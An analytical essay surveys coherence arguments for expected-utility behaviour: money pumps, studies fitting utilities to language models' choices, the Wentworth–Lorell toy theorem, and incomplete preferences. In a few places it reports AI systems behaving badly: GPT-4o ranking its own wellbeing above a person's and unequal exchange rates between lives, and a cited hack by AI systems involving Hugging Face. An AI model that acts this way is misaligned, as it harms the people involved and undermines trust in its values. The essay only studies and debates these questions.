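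The money pump index can also be hard to compute. Twenty-six periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so the study stopped at cycles of four. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed that calculating a household's mean or median index over all its cycles is too hard to be practical for large datasets. Researchers are still looking for ways around this, as in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026).

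### Language models with a budget

Researchers can easily give a language model a budget and a list of prices, and it can answer thousands of questions without tiring. In a 2023 study that Andrews summarises, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in four settings: risk, time, giving to others, and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every setting, higher than that of human subjects in similar experiments.

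With only two goods and a limited number of budgets, the model had relatively few opportunities to contradict itself. Later work found less consistency. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced how often it passed Afriat's test. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found models with intransitive preferences that money pumps could exploit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

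The resource in the GPT-3.5 study was an imaginary budget. Amounts of it can be added together because the prompt sets the prices, and the test assumes that a model with money left over would want to spend it. But a model loses nothing when it wastes an imaginary dollar. Passing the test shows that the model can answer like a careful shopper, which it may have learned to do from descriptions of careful shoppers in its training text.

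### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied models' preferences without using budgets. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak", and showed them to each model in pairs, asking which it would prefer and allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, usually asking each question ten times and presenting the two outcomes in both orders.

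From the answers, they fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation around it, with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50% when the averages are equal and approaches 100% as x's average moves ahead.

Larger models were more consistent. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better as models grew. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

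These utilities have a different unit from those based on payments. With payments, one outcome is 5 units better than another if the agent would pay $5 for the change. In this fitted model, a large difference means that the language model reliably picks one outcome over the other. Reliability isn't the same as strength of preference, because a careful agent would choose saving eleven lives over saving ten every time, just as it would choose saving a thousand over saving ten.

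When models were unsure, they often gave the same letter whichever order the outcomes appeared in. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference, so they average the two orders and record a tie. They report that averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting, which is decent evidence for their interpretation. But under this method, a model that picks a different outcome when the options swap places counts as indifferent rather than inconsistent.

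### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results of the study are its exchange rates. The researchers used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each good:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

They then calculated how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, they found that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist's life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

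These rates don't depend on the unit of utility, because finding two equally good amounts only requires a ranking. But the rate between two goods is the same at every quantity if their curves have the same slope a, and otherwise changes with quantity. For example, if U_X(N) = ln(N) + 1 and U_Y(N) = 1.2 ln(N), one unit of X is worth 2.3 units of Y, but 1,000 units of X are worth only about 728 units of Y, a reversal that a single reported rate could hide.

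Lives, or years of healthy life, play the role that money plays in the pizza story. Five lives and five lives make ten, but their utilities don't add up in the same way, because the curves give each further life less utility than the last. The study partly tested whether more is better by checking how well a logarithmic curve fitted each good. But the researchers dropped goods that fitted poorly, so the published rates describe only the goods that passed.

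A larger difference from money is that the model never gives up any lives. It compares two descriptions, and the utilities that best fit its comparisons imply a rate at which it would trade. Exchange rates derived from one utility function are always consistent with one another, even if the choices used to fit it were not. Evidence of consistency therefore has to come from the choices, not the exchange rates.

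### Do the preferred outcomes motivate anything?

If a model really values an outcome, it might work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first asked the models to choose between outcomes, then fitted the same kind of utilities as Mazeika and colleagues to those choices. In three of the four sets of outcomes, the options were lives saved, which differed by religion, nationality or animal species. The fourth set consisted of political policies. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average, and never less than 88.9%.

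Next, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund some outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked this outcome highly in half of the prompts and low in the other half. A panel of other language models then compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

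Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models could have done better, since a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons and helped reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%. The models also responded to some outcomes. Their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no outcome attached.

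Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. Their experiment comes closer to a measuring stick than the exchange rates do, since it tests whether a model will work harder to get what it prefers. But it's doubtful that effort can serve as the unit of measurement, because the experiment doesn't establish that writing better is any burden to a model, or that a model would rather save its effort when nothing is at stake. A person who ignored a bonus might dislike hard work, or might doubt that the bonus was real. A model that ignores one is even harder to interpret, and it may well take the sponsor to be fictional.

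The result does weaken one inference from *Utility Engineering*. The paper suggested that larger models use their utilities to guide decisions in realistic settings. Its evidence was that models name high-utility options when asked to choose, which is still a choice between described options. In the writing tasks, where the model had to do something to get the outcome, its ranking made no detectable difference.

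### Language models and prices

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) went back to dollars. They gave language models pairs of hotel rooms at various prices and fitted a statistical model to the choices. This type of model assigns a weight to each feature of the room and to the price. The willingness to pay for a view is the weight on the view divided by the weight on a dollar, so the method assumes that a dollar always counts the same.

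Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested almost exactly the condition derived from payments. They described an imaginary customer and then asked a model two kinds of questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms:

- What is the most this customer would pay for the item?
- Given two offers with prices, how much would the price of the second have to change for the customer to be indifferent between them?

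If a customer's utility is quasi-linear, the most they would pay for each of two options determines the price difference that would make them indifferent between the two. For example, if a customer would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $250 for another, and both cost $200, the second would have to be $50 cheaper for the customer to be indifferent. If the customer pays p to swap x for y, we learn only that u(y) − u(x) is at least p, but if they are indifferent about paying p, we learn that u(y) − u(x) = p. So the indifference amounts around any cycle of swaps must add up to exactly zero, while the payments only have to add up to zero or less.

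Ford and colleagues tested six models with 300 questions, asking each question 15 times in separate conversations and averaging the answers. They ran two tests. The first checked whether the amount for going from offer A to offer B equalled the total for going by way of a third offer. The second checked whether the amount for going from A to B equalled the difference between the maximum prices for the two offers. The table counts the comparisons in which the two figures differed by more than chance would explain. The last column counts the cases in the second test where the two figures clearly favoured opposite offers.

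| Model | Direct answer against two steps (of 96) | Direct answer against maximum prices (of 48) | Opposite offers favoured (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 20 | 1 |

Qwen probably looks the most consistent only because its answers vary so much from one attempt to the next that the tests can't distinguish inconsistency from noise. Even the best-fitting set of utilities missed its hotel answers by 44.9% of the typical price, a larger error than for any other model.

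For flights and apartments, the best utilities were off by 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price, depending on the model. For hotels, the range was 18.9% to 44.9%. Ford and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference, because they asked a different pattern of questions about hotels. An error of 2% might not matter to someone booking a flight, but an error of 20% could easily change which hotel room they get.

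They also divided a few simple changes, each to a single feature, into 2, 8 or 16 smaller steps. For every model, the total over 8 or 16 steps was further from the direct answer than the total over 2. They tried this on only four cases, but the result is a reason for caution when building a utility function by adding up payments along chains, because small errors at each step can accumulate.

These tables of answers are compatible with a consistent ranking of the offers, just as the agent who undoes two $1 upgrades for $1.50 ranks toppings consistently. In most of the failed comparisons, the two methods favoured the same offer, or at least didn't clearly favour different ones, but they disagreed about how much better one offer was than the other. This may partly explain why models look so coherent when researchers only ask which of two outcomes they prefer, and less coherent when researchers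 ask for amounts.

The resource in this study is the imaginary customer's money. The researchers assumed that dollars add and that a lower price is better, and they tested whether one quasi-linear utility function could account for the answers. A poor fit might therefore come from wealth effects or a tight budget rather than inconsistency. That explanation is more plausible for a month's rent than for a hotel room, yet hotels had the worst fit.

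The answers also concern what a customer would want, so they aren't evidence about what the model itself wants. They don't show that models do worse than people either, because Ford and colleagues had no human subjects. Ford and colleagues suggest putting the same questions to people, who might also do poorly, since people have asked twice as much for a mug as they would pay for one.

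## Coherence without money: limiting what the utility function is about

In August 2024, Wentworth and David Lorell published a toy coherence theorem that involves no payments. All of its content comes from requiring the utility function to depend only on how things end up.

### The toy theorem

Time runs in steps up to a final moment, T. At each step the agent sees the complete state of the world and acts, and its action determines the next state without randomness. The agent knows where each action leads. Its policy can depend on the state and the time, but it has no memory outside the state. Each final state X has a value V(X), while earlier states and actions have none.

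A policy is optimal if, from every position, it takes the agent to the best final state still within reach. If all final states are equally good, every policy is optimal, so that case is trivial. A policy reveals a preference for X over Y if it ends in X when it could have ended in Y. This preference conflicts with another if, from some other position, the policy ends in Y when it could have ended in X. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the policies that are optimal only in the trivial case are exactly those whose revealed preferences conflict across all the final states.

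Three states are enough to show how this works. Suppose an agent can swap its pizza for either of the other two toppings at every step, free of charge, and eats whatever it holds at time T. Its policy is to keep the pizza it has. If it starts with anchovy, it ends with anchovy when it could have had pepperoni or mushroom. The policy is therefore optimal only if

V(anchovy) ≥ V(pepperoni) and V(anchovy) ≥ V(mushroom).

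The same reasoning, applied to an agent that starts with pepperoni, shows that V(pepperoni) is at least as high as the other two values. Starting with mushroom gives the same result for V(mushroom), so all three values must be equal. If the agent likes mushroom even slightly more than anchovy, its policy sometimes gives it a worse dinner than it could have had for free.

The policy "always swap to mushroom" passes the test, since it is optimal if mushroom has value 1 and the others have value 0. To tell the two policies apart, an observer has to know what the agent does from several starting points, because an agent that we only ever see holding on to anchovy might like anchovy.

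The general proof goes as follows.

1. Work out the value of earlier states by going backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the highest value among the states that the agent can move to next:

   V(S, t) = max V(S′, t+1), over all S′ within one move of S.

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a state with the highest value available. Suppose the agent could move to either A or B from two different states, and the policy picks A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have the same value, because the first choice requires A to be worth at least as much as B and the second requires the reverse. An optimal policy never loses value along the way, so if it leads from A to a final state X and from B to a final state Y, X and Y must also have the same value. If X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z, so when these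 links connect every final state, all the values are the same. If they don't, we can group the final states that must be equal. The remaining revealed preferences place some groups above others and never form a cycle, so we can list the groups from worst to best and use each group's position as its value. The policy is optimal for these values, and they aren't all the same.

A cycle is a conflict even if the policy never reverses a particular choice. If an agent picks anchovy over pepperoni, pepperoni over mushroom and mushroom over anchovy, any utility function that fits must satisfy V(anchovy) ≥ V(pepperoni) ≥ V(mushroom) ≥ V(anchovy), which again makes them all equal. This is the no-positive-cycle condition with every payment set to zero. No cycle of zeros has a positive total, so a constant utility function always fits. The remaining question is whether a non-constant one also fits.

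Critics of coherence arguments often say that nobody is trying to pump money out of them, and that they would notice if anyone tried. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem avoids this objection because it involves no trader. The agent that keeps its pizza misses a better one, and nobody else gains.

Another common complaint is that real agents aren't perfectly optimal. Wentworth and Lorell say the theorem extends easily to nearly optimal policies. If a policy always ends within ε of the best available value, two final states in direct conflict can differ in value by at most ε, and two states at opposite ends of a chain of n conflicts by at most nε. So the agent that keeps its pizza may prefer mushroom, but by too little to be worth a swap.

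### Rewards along the way

The theorem rules out no policy if the agent can collect value at every step. Suppose the final pizzas are worth between 0 and 10 units, and we add a reward of 11 units each time the agent does what its policy prescribes. An agent that departs from the policy once loses 11 units and can gain at most 10 at the end, so any policy is optimal. Shah's construction is much the same, but it attaches the reward to whole histories instead of single steps.

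The backward calculation shows where the freedom comes from. With rewards at each step, it becomes

V(S, t) = max [r(S, S′, t) + V(S′, t+1)],

where r is the reward for moving from S to S′ at time t. We can choose r separately for each move, so we can always make the agent's actual move the best one. Without r, a move can be good only because of where it eventually leads.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a meaningful constraint when a system's aims are far from its choices. If a system is incoherent by their standard but some utility function still fits it well, that function must mostly be about things close to the system's own actions. They compare this to electric fields. We could produce any field by placing positive and negative charges freely, so we couldn't rule any field out. But in a region without charges, the field must obey much stricter equations. For example,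 as much of it must flow out of any small volume as flows in. Rewards correspond to the charges, and the theorem describes choices in the reward-free region between them.

The region doesn't have to extend to the end of time. A reader asked about adding value at one intermediate moment, and was told that the theorem could accommodate this, and sparse rewards in general, as long as plenty of time passes without reward. An agent rewarded once a year would still face constraints on what it does in the months between.

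### Routes that lead to the same place

Revealed preferences can conflict only if different routes lead to the same final states. The same reader gave the example of a building with a front door and a side door, either of which leads to both Prize Room A and Prize Room B. A visitor who goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door must value the two rooms equally. But suppose the state includes the visitor's route, and we add 3 units for walking in a straight line. Reaching Room A from the front is now a different final state from reaching it from the side, so the two choices no longer conflict, because the visitor may simply prefer going straight to turning a corner.

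Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, pointed out the general condition in the discussion below the theorem. If the agent always starts from the same place, and the possible routes branch but never rejoin, then only one route leads to each final state. We can therefore explain any behaviour as the best way of reaching the state where the agent ends up. One reply called this technically correct.

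The laws of physics, as Byrnes describes them, never completely erase information. In principle, the exact positions and speeds of all the air molecules on 1 January 2050 reflect whether someone used their little finger in 2024. A preference for never using that finger is therefore equivalent to some absurdly complicated preference about air molecules in 2050, which might seem to defeat the theorem in the real world.

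Byrnes considers this an irrelevant technicality, since nobody could measure the difference. As far as anyone can tell, many different routes lead to the same result. A person who cares only about what a history ledger contains in 2050 could do as they liked for 25 years, then hack into the ledger and change it. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that the person really has preferences about their own conduct, and that the ledger is just a way of implementing them.

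That is a sensible way to draw the line, but it is a judgement about which differences between final states count. The same difficulty arises with Ngo's traveller, who comes home sunburned and remembering San Jose. The theorem doesn't justify ignoring the sunburn.

### What the agent can't see

Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They say that adding chance to the moves is fairly easy, but that the proof fails completely if the agent can't see part of the state.

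Suppose an agent loves mushroom pizza and dislikes anchovy. One closed box holds a mushroom pizza, an identical one holds an anchovy pizza, and the agent always opens the left box. Because it doesn't know which box is which, it gets mushroom in some states and anchovy in others, although both pizzas are within reach each time. Step 2 of the proof would wrongly imply that it values them equally.

The agent can't tell which state it is in, so the value of an earlier state no longer guides its choice. It has to act on its beliefs, and the best action may be to gather or record information, such as by writing "mushroom" on one of the lids. Wentworth and Lorell would like a version of the theorem that derives the agent's probabilities along with its values, as Savage's theorem does, but they don't have one.

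They also say that coherence concerns revealed preferences, and that it applies to any system that makes choices, even if we think its real preferences are something else. But as the boxes show, when information is hidden, an agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences, so an observer who misjudges the beliefs will see a conflict where there isn't one. Real agents almost never see the complete state of the world, so this problem seriously limits our ability to apply the theorem to unfamiliar systems.

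### What does the work of money

In 2022 Wentworth wrote that coherence theorems all need something that works like money, but the 2024 theorem has no resource. In the discussion, he described the focus on resources as his old view, which he had moved away from over the previous year or so. He didn't think it was wrong, because people will train AI systems to be efficient with the resources that people care about. He said the new theorem needs only a notion of space and time, to define what is far away from the agent, and he considered this a much weaker assumption.

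In the pizza money pump, money lets us compare the agent's position before and after the trades, and monotonicity guarantees that the agent cares about the difference. The toy theorem instead uses routes that meet, which let us compare what the agent does when it can reach the same final states from different places.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent cares which pizza it gets. Wentworth and Lorell set aside the case of equal values as trivial. If an agent keeps whatever pizza it has, the theorem implies only that either it isn't choosing optimally or it has no preference between pizzas. The same two possibilities applied to the robot connected to a lamp until each twitch cost it a cent.

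We can put money into the final state and see what changes. Suppose the agent has $3 and there are three steps. At each step it can keep its pizza or pay $1 to move to the next topping in the circle from anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom and back to anchovy. Each state consists of a topping and an amount of money. The agent's policy is to pay whenever it can. If it starts with anchovy, it ends with anchovy and nothing in its pocket, when it could have kept both the pizza and the $3. The policy is optimal only if

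V(anchovy, $0) ≥ V(anchovy, $3).

The toy theorem doesn't exclude this. Let V(x, m) = −m, so each dollar the agent has left at the end lowers the value by 1. These values aren't all equal, and the policy is optimal for them because it gets rid of as much money as possible in the time available. So the original money pump, which is supposed to be the clearest case of incoherence, passes the toy theorem's test. To exclude it, we have to assume that more money is better, which makes V(anchovy, $3) greater than V(anchovy, $0).

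So money can be part of the final state, but including it isn't enough. Additivity is already built into the setting, because the moves are known and paying $1 always takes the agent from m dollars to m − 1. Monotonicity would be an extra assumption about V, since the theorem requires only that V not be constant.

Money also provides a unit. The values in step 5 of the proof only rank the final states. If we include money and assume quasi-linear utility, an agent that will give up $1 but not $2 to end with mushroom instead of anchovy must value the difference at between $1 and $2. The toy theorem therefore replaces money for detecting some incoherent policies, but not for measuring how much the agent wants things.

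A commenter also disputed Wentworth's claim that he needs only space and time, arguing that we can take any system, find its effects on some distant region, and describe that region so that those effects score highest. Every system would then count as optimising something far away. Ruling out such descriptions in advance again limits what the agent may care about, much as picking a list of resources does.

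The commenter has a point. The theorem doesn't need a resource, but someone has to decide which final states count as different. That may well be easier than identifying a currency. An observer who knows nothing about what a program values could still describe the world at time T coarsely enough to lose most information about its past. But a coarse description might also leave out what the program values.

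### Does the theorem assume what it was meant to show?

Coherence arguments usually start with an agent's preferences and try to derive a utility function. The same commenter objected that Wentworth and Lorell start with values already assigned to outcomes, which skips most of the derivation. Wentworth replied that he starts with utility over distant things to express what it means to optimise them, and then asks which policies do so.

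This answer is fair if the theorem is an account of what long-range optimisation involves, but it doesn't support the prediction that an advanced AI system will care about distant outcomes. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah saw no reason to assume this. He imagined an agent that could predict the future very accurately and knew how to change it, but whose predictions didn't affect what it did. It would seem intelligent, but it wouldn't be goal-directed in Grace's sense of consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah agreed that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from coherence.

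In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a comment under Shah's post, arguing that Shah had missed how the argument works. He considered an AI system that has circular preferences among apples, bananas and cherries and pays a penny for each swap. He said that almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles, as natural selection does in organisms. He expects training to eliminate a preference for histories full of circular trades, though such a preference is possible in theory.

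He cited, as a real example, a hack by AI systems involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that systems with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

A commenter replied that the argument has two parts: that the agent cares about outcomes, and that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave in the dangerous ways people worry about, such as gathering resources. Shah had only said that the first part needs a separate argument, and Yudkowsky had now supplied one, based on how developers train AI systems. The commenter thought it was a good argument and strongly expected powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But the argument isn't a proof, and the commenter considered that gap important because alignment researchers might be able to use it.

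Others objected to this division. One said that "coherence arguments" has always covered a wide range of arguments, many of which imply goal-directed behaviour, and that the title of Shah's post was false and had misled many people. The defender of the title replied that people have never used the term to include a prediction about what AI developers will do. The dispute is mostly about a label, because both sides accept that training can favour agents that care about outcomes. They differ over how safely we can assume it will.

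One exchange was about a hypothetical class of unruly high-school students running a pretend stock market. The students don't care about ending up with a lot of fake money, but they love pushing share prices to numbers like 69 and 666. The commenter who had defended Shah's title said that coherence theorems would fail there, since the market would be full of obvious profit opportunities that nobody took. The reply was that students who trade this way would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade coherently.

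The reply works only if running out of money removes a student's influence. If the teacher tops up everyone's account each morning, the pranksters can carry on all year. Similarly, training eliminates a preference only if acting on it lowers the system's score. Grading final results trains a system to reach them, but a preference about how to reach them can survive if it doesn't make them harder to reach. If developers also mark a system down for certain actions, such as lying, training may even create preferences of this kind. If Yudkowsky is right about the Hugging Face hack, it is good evidence that training can produce agents that work effectively towards a distant result, but much weaker evidence that such agents care about nothing else.

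Yudkowsky's argument also reintroduces something like money. His fruit trader loses a penny on each swap, and he mentions creatures that waste energy by running in circles. But suppose we train an agent in the world of free pizza swaps and grade it only on the pizza it holds at time T. It could cycle through the toppings a hundred times, stop at the best one and still get full marks, and its policy would be optimal by the toy theorem's standard. Training would discourage the cycling only if each swap used up something the agent needed to score well, such as time, energy or money.

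## Options that money does not rank

To read a utility function off an agent's payments, we have to assume that for any two options there is a price at which the agent switches from preferring one to preferring the other. Some agents may have no such price. Suppose someone can't decide between job offers as a lawyer and as a musician. If they were indifferent, an extra $1 a year from the law firm would make them prefer the law job. More likely, they would still be torn. Then they have a preference gap, which means they prefer neither option and slightly improving one doesn't change this.

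This small-improvement test works only if more money is better. A utility function that treated the gap as a tie would require

u(law) = u(music) = u(law + $1),

so the extra dollar would be worth nothing. If the agent does prefer law + $1 to law, no utility function over jobs and money fits its preferences. They violate completeness, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that rules out gaps.

Gaps are easy to miss because an agent that has to choose will choose something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because the people who supply it must always choose one of two alternatives and can't answer that the two aren't comparable. This can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Mazeika and colleagues had a similar problem because they counted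 a language model as indifferent if its answer depended on the order of the options. They could have looked for gaps by slightly improving one outcome and asking again.

### Intervals instead of prices

Suppose an agent that holds x prefers to trade it for y if the trade costs less than $3, and prefers to keep x if the trade costs more than $8. Between those prices it has no preference. We can describe this agent with a set of quasi-linear utility functions in which y is worth d dollars more than x, with d ranging from 3 to 8 across the set. The agent prefers one option to another only when that option has higher utility in every function. At $2, trading has higher utility in every function, and at $9, keeping x does. At $5, trading has higher utility in some functions but not in others.

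*Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) suggests that such a set may arise because people consider several utility functions reasonable. When these functions conflict, people reach no overall judgement. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes ways to measure how incomplete an agent's preferences are, including separate measures for beliefs and tastes. For our agent, a natural measure is the width of the interval, which is $5.

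Unlike prices, the intervals for two steps don't always add up to the interval for the whole change. Suppose the set contains two functions. In one, y is worth $3 more than x, and z is worth $4 more than y. In the other, the differences are $8 and $2. The agent would then swap x for z at any price under $7 and refuse at any price over $10. If we knew only the intervals for the two steps, $3 to $8 and $2 to $4, we could conclude only that the interval for the whole change lay between $5 and $12.

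We also learn less from each payment. If an agent without gaps pays $7 to swap x for y, then y is worth at least $7 more to it than x. If our agent pays $7, we learn only that y is worth at least $7 more than x under at least one function in its set. It might pay $7 to go from x to y on Monday and accept $4 to go back on Tuesday, without acting against any preference. It would then have x again, but $3 less. The most it can lose on such a round trip is $5, the width of the interval.

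Money can rank gambles over options even when it doesn't rank the options themselves. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes holds the law contract and which holds the music contract, and someone then adds $1 to the left envelope. The left envelope now offers the same chance of each contract as the right one, plus a dollar. But depending on how the coin landed, the agent is choosing either between law + $1 and music or between music + $1 and law, and it has no preference in either case. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that a rational agent must still prefer the left envelope. That seems right, since the agent doesn't know which contract it would be giving up.

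A set of utility functions can represent gaps in an agent's preferences but not cycles. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports signs of both in the same experimental data on choice under uncertainty. Some models allow both, but the paper notes that nobody has tested one on data. So an interval may still be too simple to describe some people's preferences.

### What the theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or else be liable to choose dominated strategies. He pointed out that two of the results people usually cite, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem, assume completeness and are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences.

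The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent with gaps in its preferences will waste something. Under the theorem, a policy that chooses actions based on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with gaps will waste anything. Wentworth and Lorell's later toy theorem doesn't show this either, because it gives each final state a single value.

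Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro assumed that preferences without cycles rank all the options. The person choosing between law and music is a counterexample, since their preferences contain no cycle but don't rank the two jobs.

### The money pump against gaps

A money pump might still show what the theorems don't. The simplest one against gaps has two steps:

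1. The agent holds the law job and may swap it for the music job.
2. If it swaps, it may swap the music job for the law job with $1 less.

The agent has no preference between the jobs, so it might make the first swap. It also has no preference between music and law − $1, so it might make the second. It would then have the law job and $1 less than if it had refused both offers.

But its preferences don't require it to make either swap. Thornley proposes blocking the pump with a rule against taking any option worse than one already turned down. Once the agent has turned down the law job, it won't accept the same job with $1 less, so it keeps the music job.

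Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A, and the rule now forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences only if the remaining option, C, were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. An agent with foresight would have taken A, because both later options were worse.

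Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, agrees that the two-step pump is unconvincing as a way of exploiting someone, because the agent may stop after the first swap. He offers a longer one that turns the agent's caution against it. With the two jobs, it goes like this:

1. The agent holds the law job. It may pay $1 to keep it, and the dealing ends.
2. If it declines, it may pay $2 to keep the law job, and the dealing ends.
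3. If it declines again, it may swap to the music job for free, and the dealing ends.
4. If it declines once more, it may keep the law job for free or take the music job with $1 less.

At step 4, the agent might choose either. If it goes on from step 3, it might end with music − $1 and can't end with anything it prefers to music, so a cautious agent takes the music job at step 3. Step 2 is then a choice between law − $2 and music, and again the agent might choose either. If it goes on from step 1, it might end with law − $2 and can't end with anything it prefers to law − $1. So the agent pays $1 at the start, although it could have kept the law job for free by declining every offer.

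This reasoning assumes that only the options still ahead matter to a choice, but under Thornley's rule the options already turned down matter too. An agent that follows the rule won't take music − $1 at step 4, because it turned down music at step 3. Nor will it pay $2 at step 2 after refusing to pay $1. If it declines the first offer, it will end with either the law job or the music job at no cost. The law job is better than law − $1 and the music job is not worse, so by the same caution the agent should now refuse to pay.

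Gustafsson considers a closely related approach, on which an agent abandons a plan only if it prefers to. He accepts that his argument fails if rationality requires this, but denies that it does. By step 4, the music job at full pay is gone, and he sees nothing irrational in ignoring an opportunity that no longer exists.

That may be a good reason to think an agent is free to break the rule, but Thornley needs only the claim that an agent is free to follow it. Gustafsson himself says that sticking to a plan in this way doesn't require choosing against a preference, and an agent that sticks to its plan avoids the loss. So his argument could be right about what rationality requires without showing that capable agents will have complete preferences.

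The rule does make the agent harder to measure. An agent with the music job may refuse law − $1 if it once turned down law, but accept the same offer if it never had the chance to take law. An observer needs to know what the agent has already refused, as well as what it holds.

In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against gaps without using a money pump. Two of their principles are that a lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's, and that a lottery is better if it clearly improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good. With some modest further assumptions, they show that these principles rule out many kinds of incompleteness. Their conclusion is about which outcomes are morally better or better for a person, so even if they are right,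 it doesn't follow that an agent with gaps in its preferences will lose money.

### Would an agent fill its gaps?

Wentworth wrote in 2019 that there was nothing inherently wrong with an agent that refuses to swap mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. He and Lorell take this back in *Why Not Subagents* (2023), crediting an argument by Nate Soares. They think an agent with such gaps in its preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to choices that fill them.

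Their example is a pair of people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. Leaving out two toppings whose place in the ranking they agree on, their utilities are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

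Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and somebody offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and somebody offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree to drop both vetoes, John's rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

If the second situation is three times as likely as the first, the deal would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. David drops his veto with probability 1/3, and John always drops his. The chance of ending with anchovy stays at 75%, but the 25% chance of mushroom becomes a 25% chance of pepperoni. John's average goes from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

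They argue that a similar trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A but can't rank C against either, the pattern that reveals a gap in the small-improvement test. If the agent has no such triple, we can treat its remaining gaps as ties and fit a utility function. They conclude that agents will tend to fill their gaps and become utility maximisers, though they present the argument as a sketch rather than a rigorous proof.

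One reader pointed out that the contract doesn't secure every sure gain. If the pair have mushroom and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they will take the anchovy but end up with pepperoni only one time in three.

Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents* that John and David have trouble only because they assess each swap in isolation. If they foresaw both offers, they would accept anchovy to get pepperoni, without a contract and without ranking anchovy against anything. An agent that can't foresee the offers won't notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated part of this, suggesting that the foresight might come from a designer, evolution or a training process that sets a short-sighted agent's preferences.

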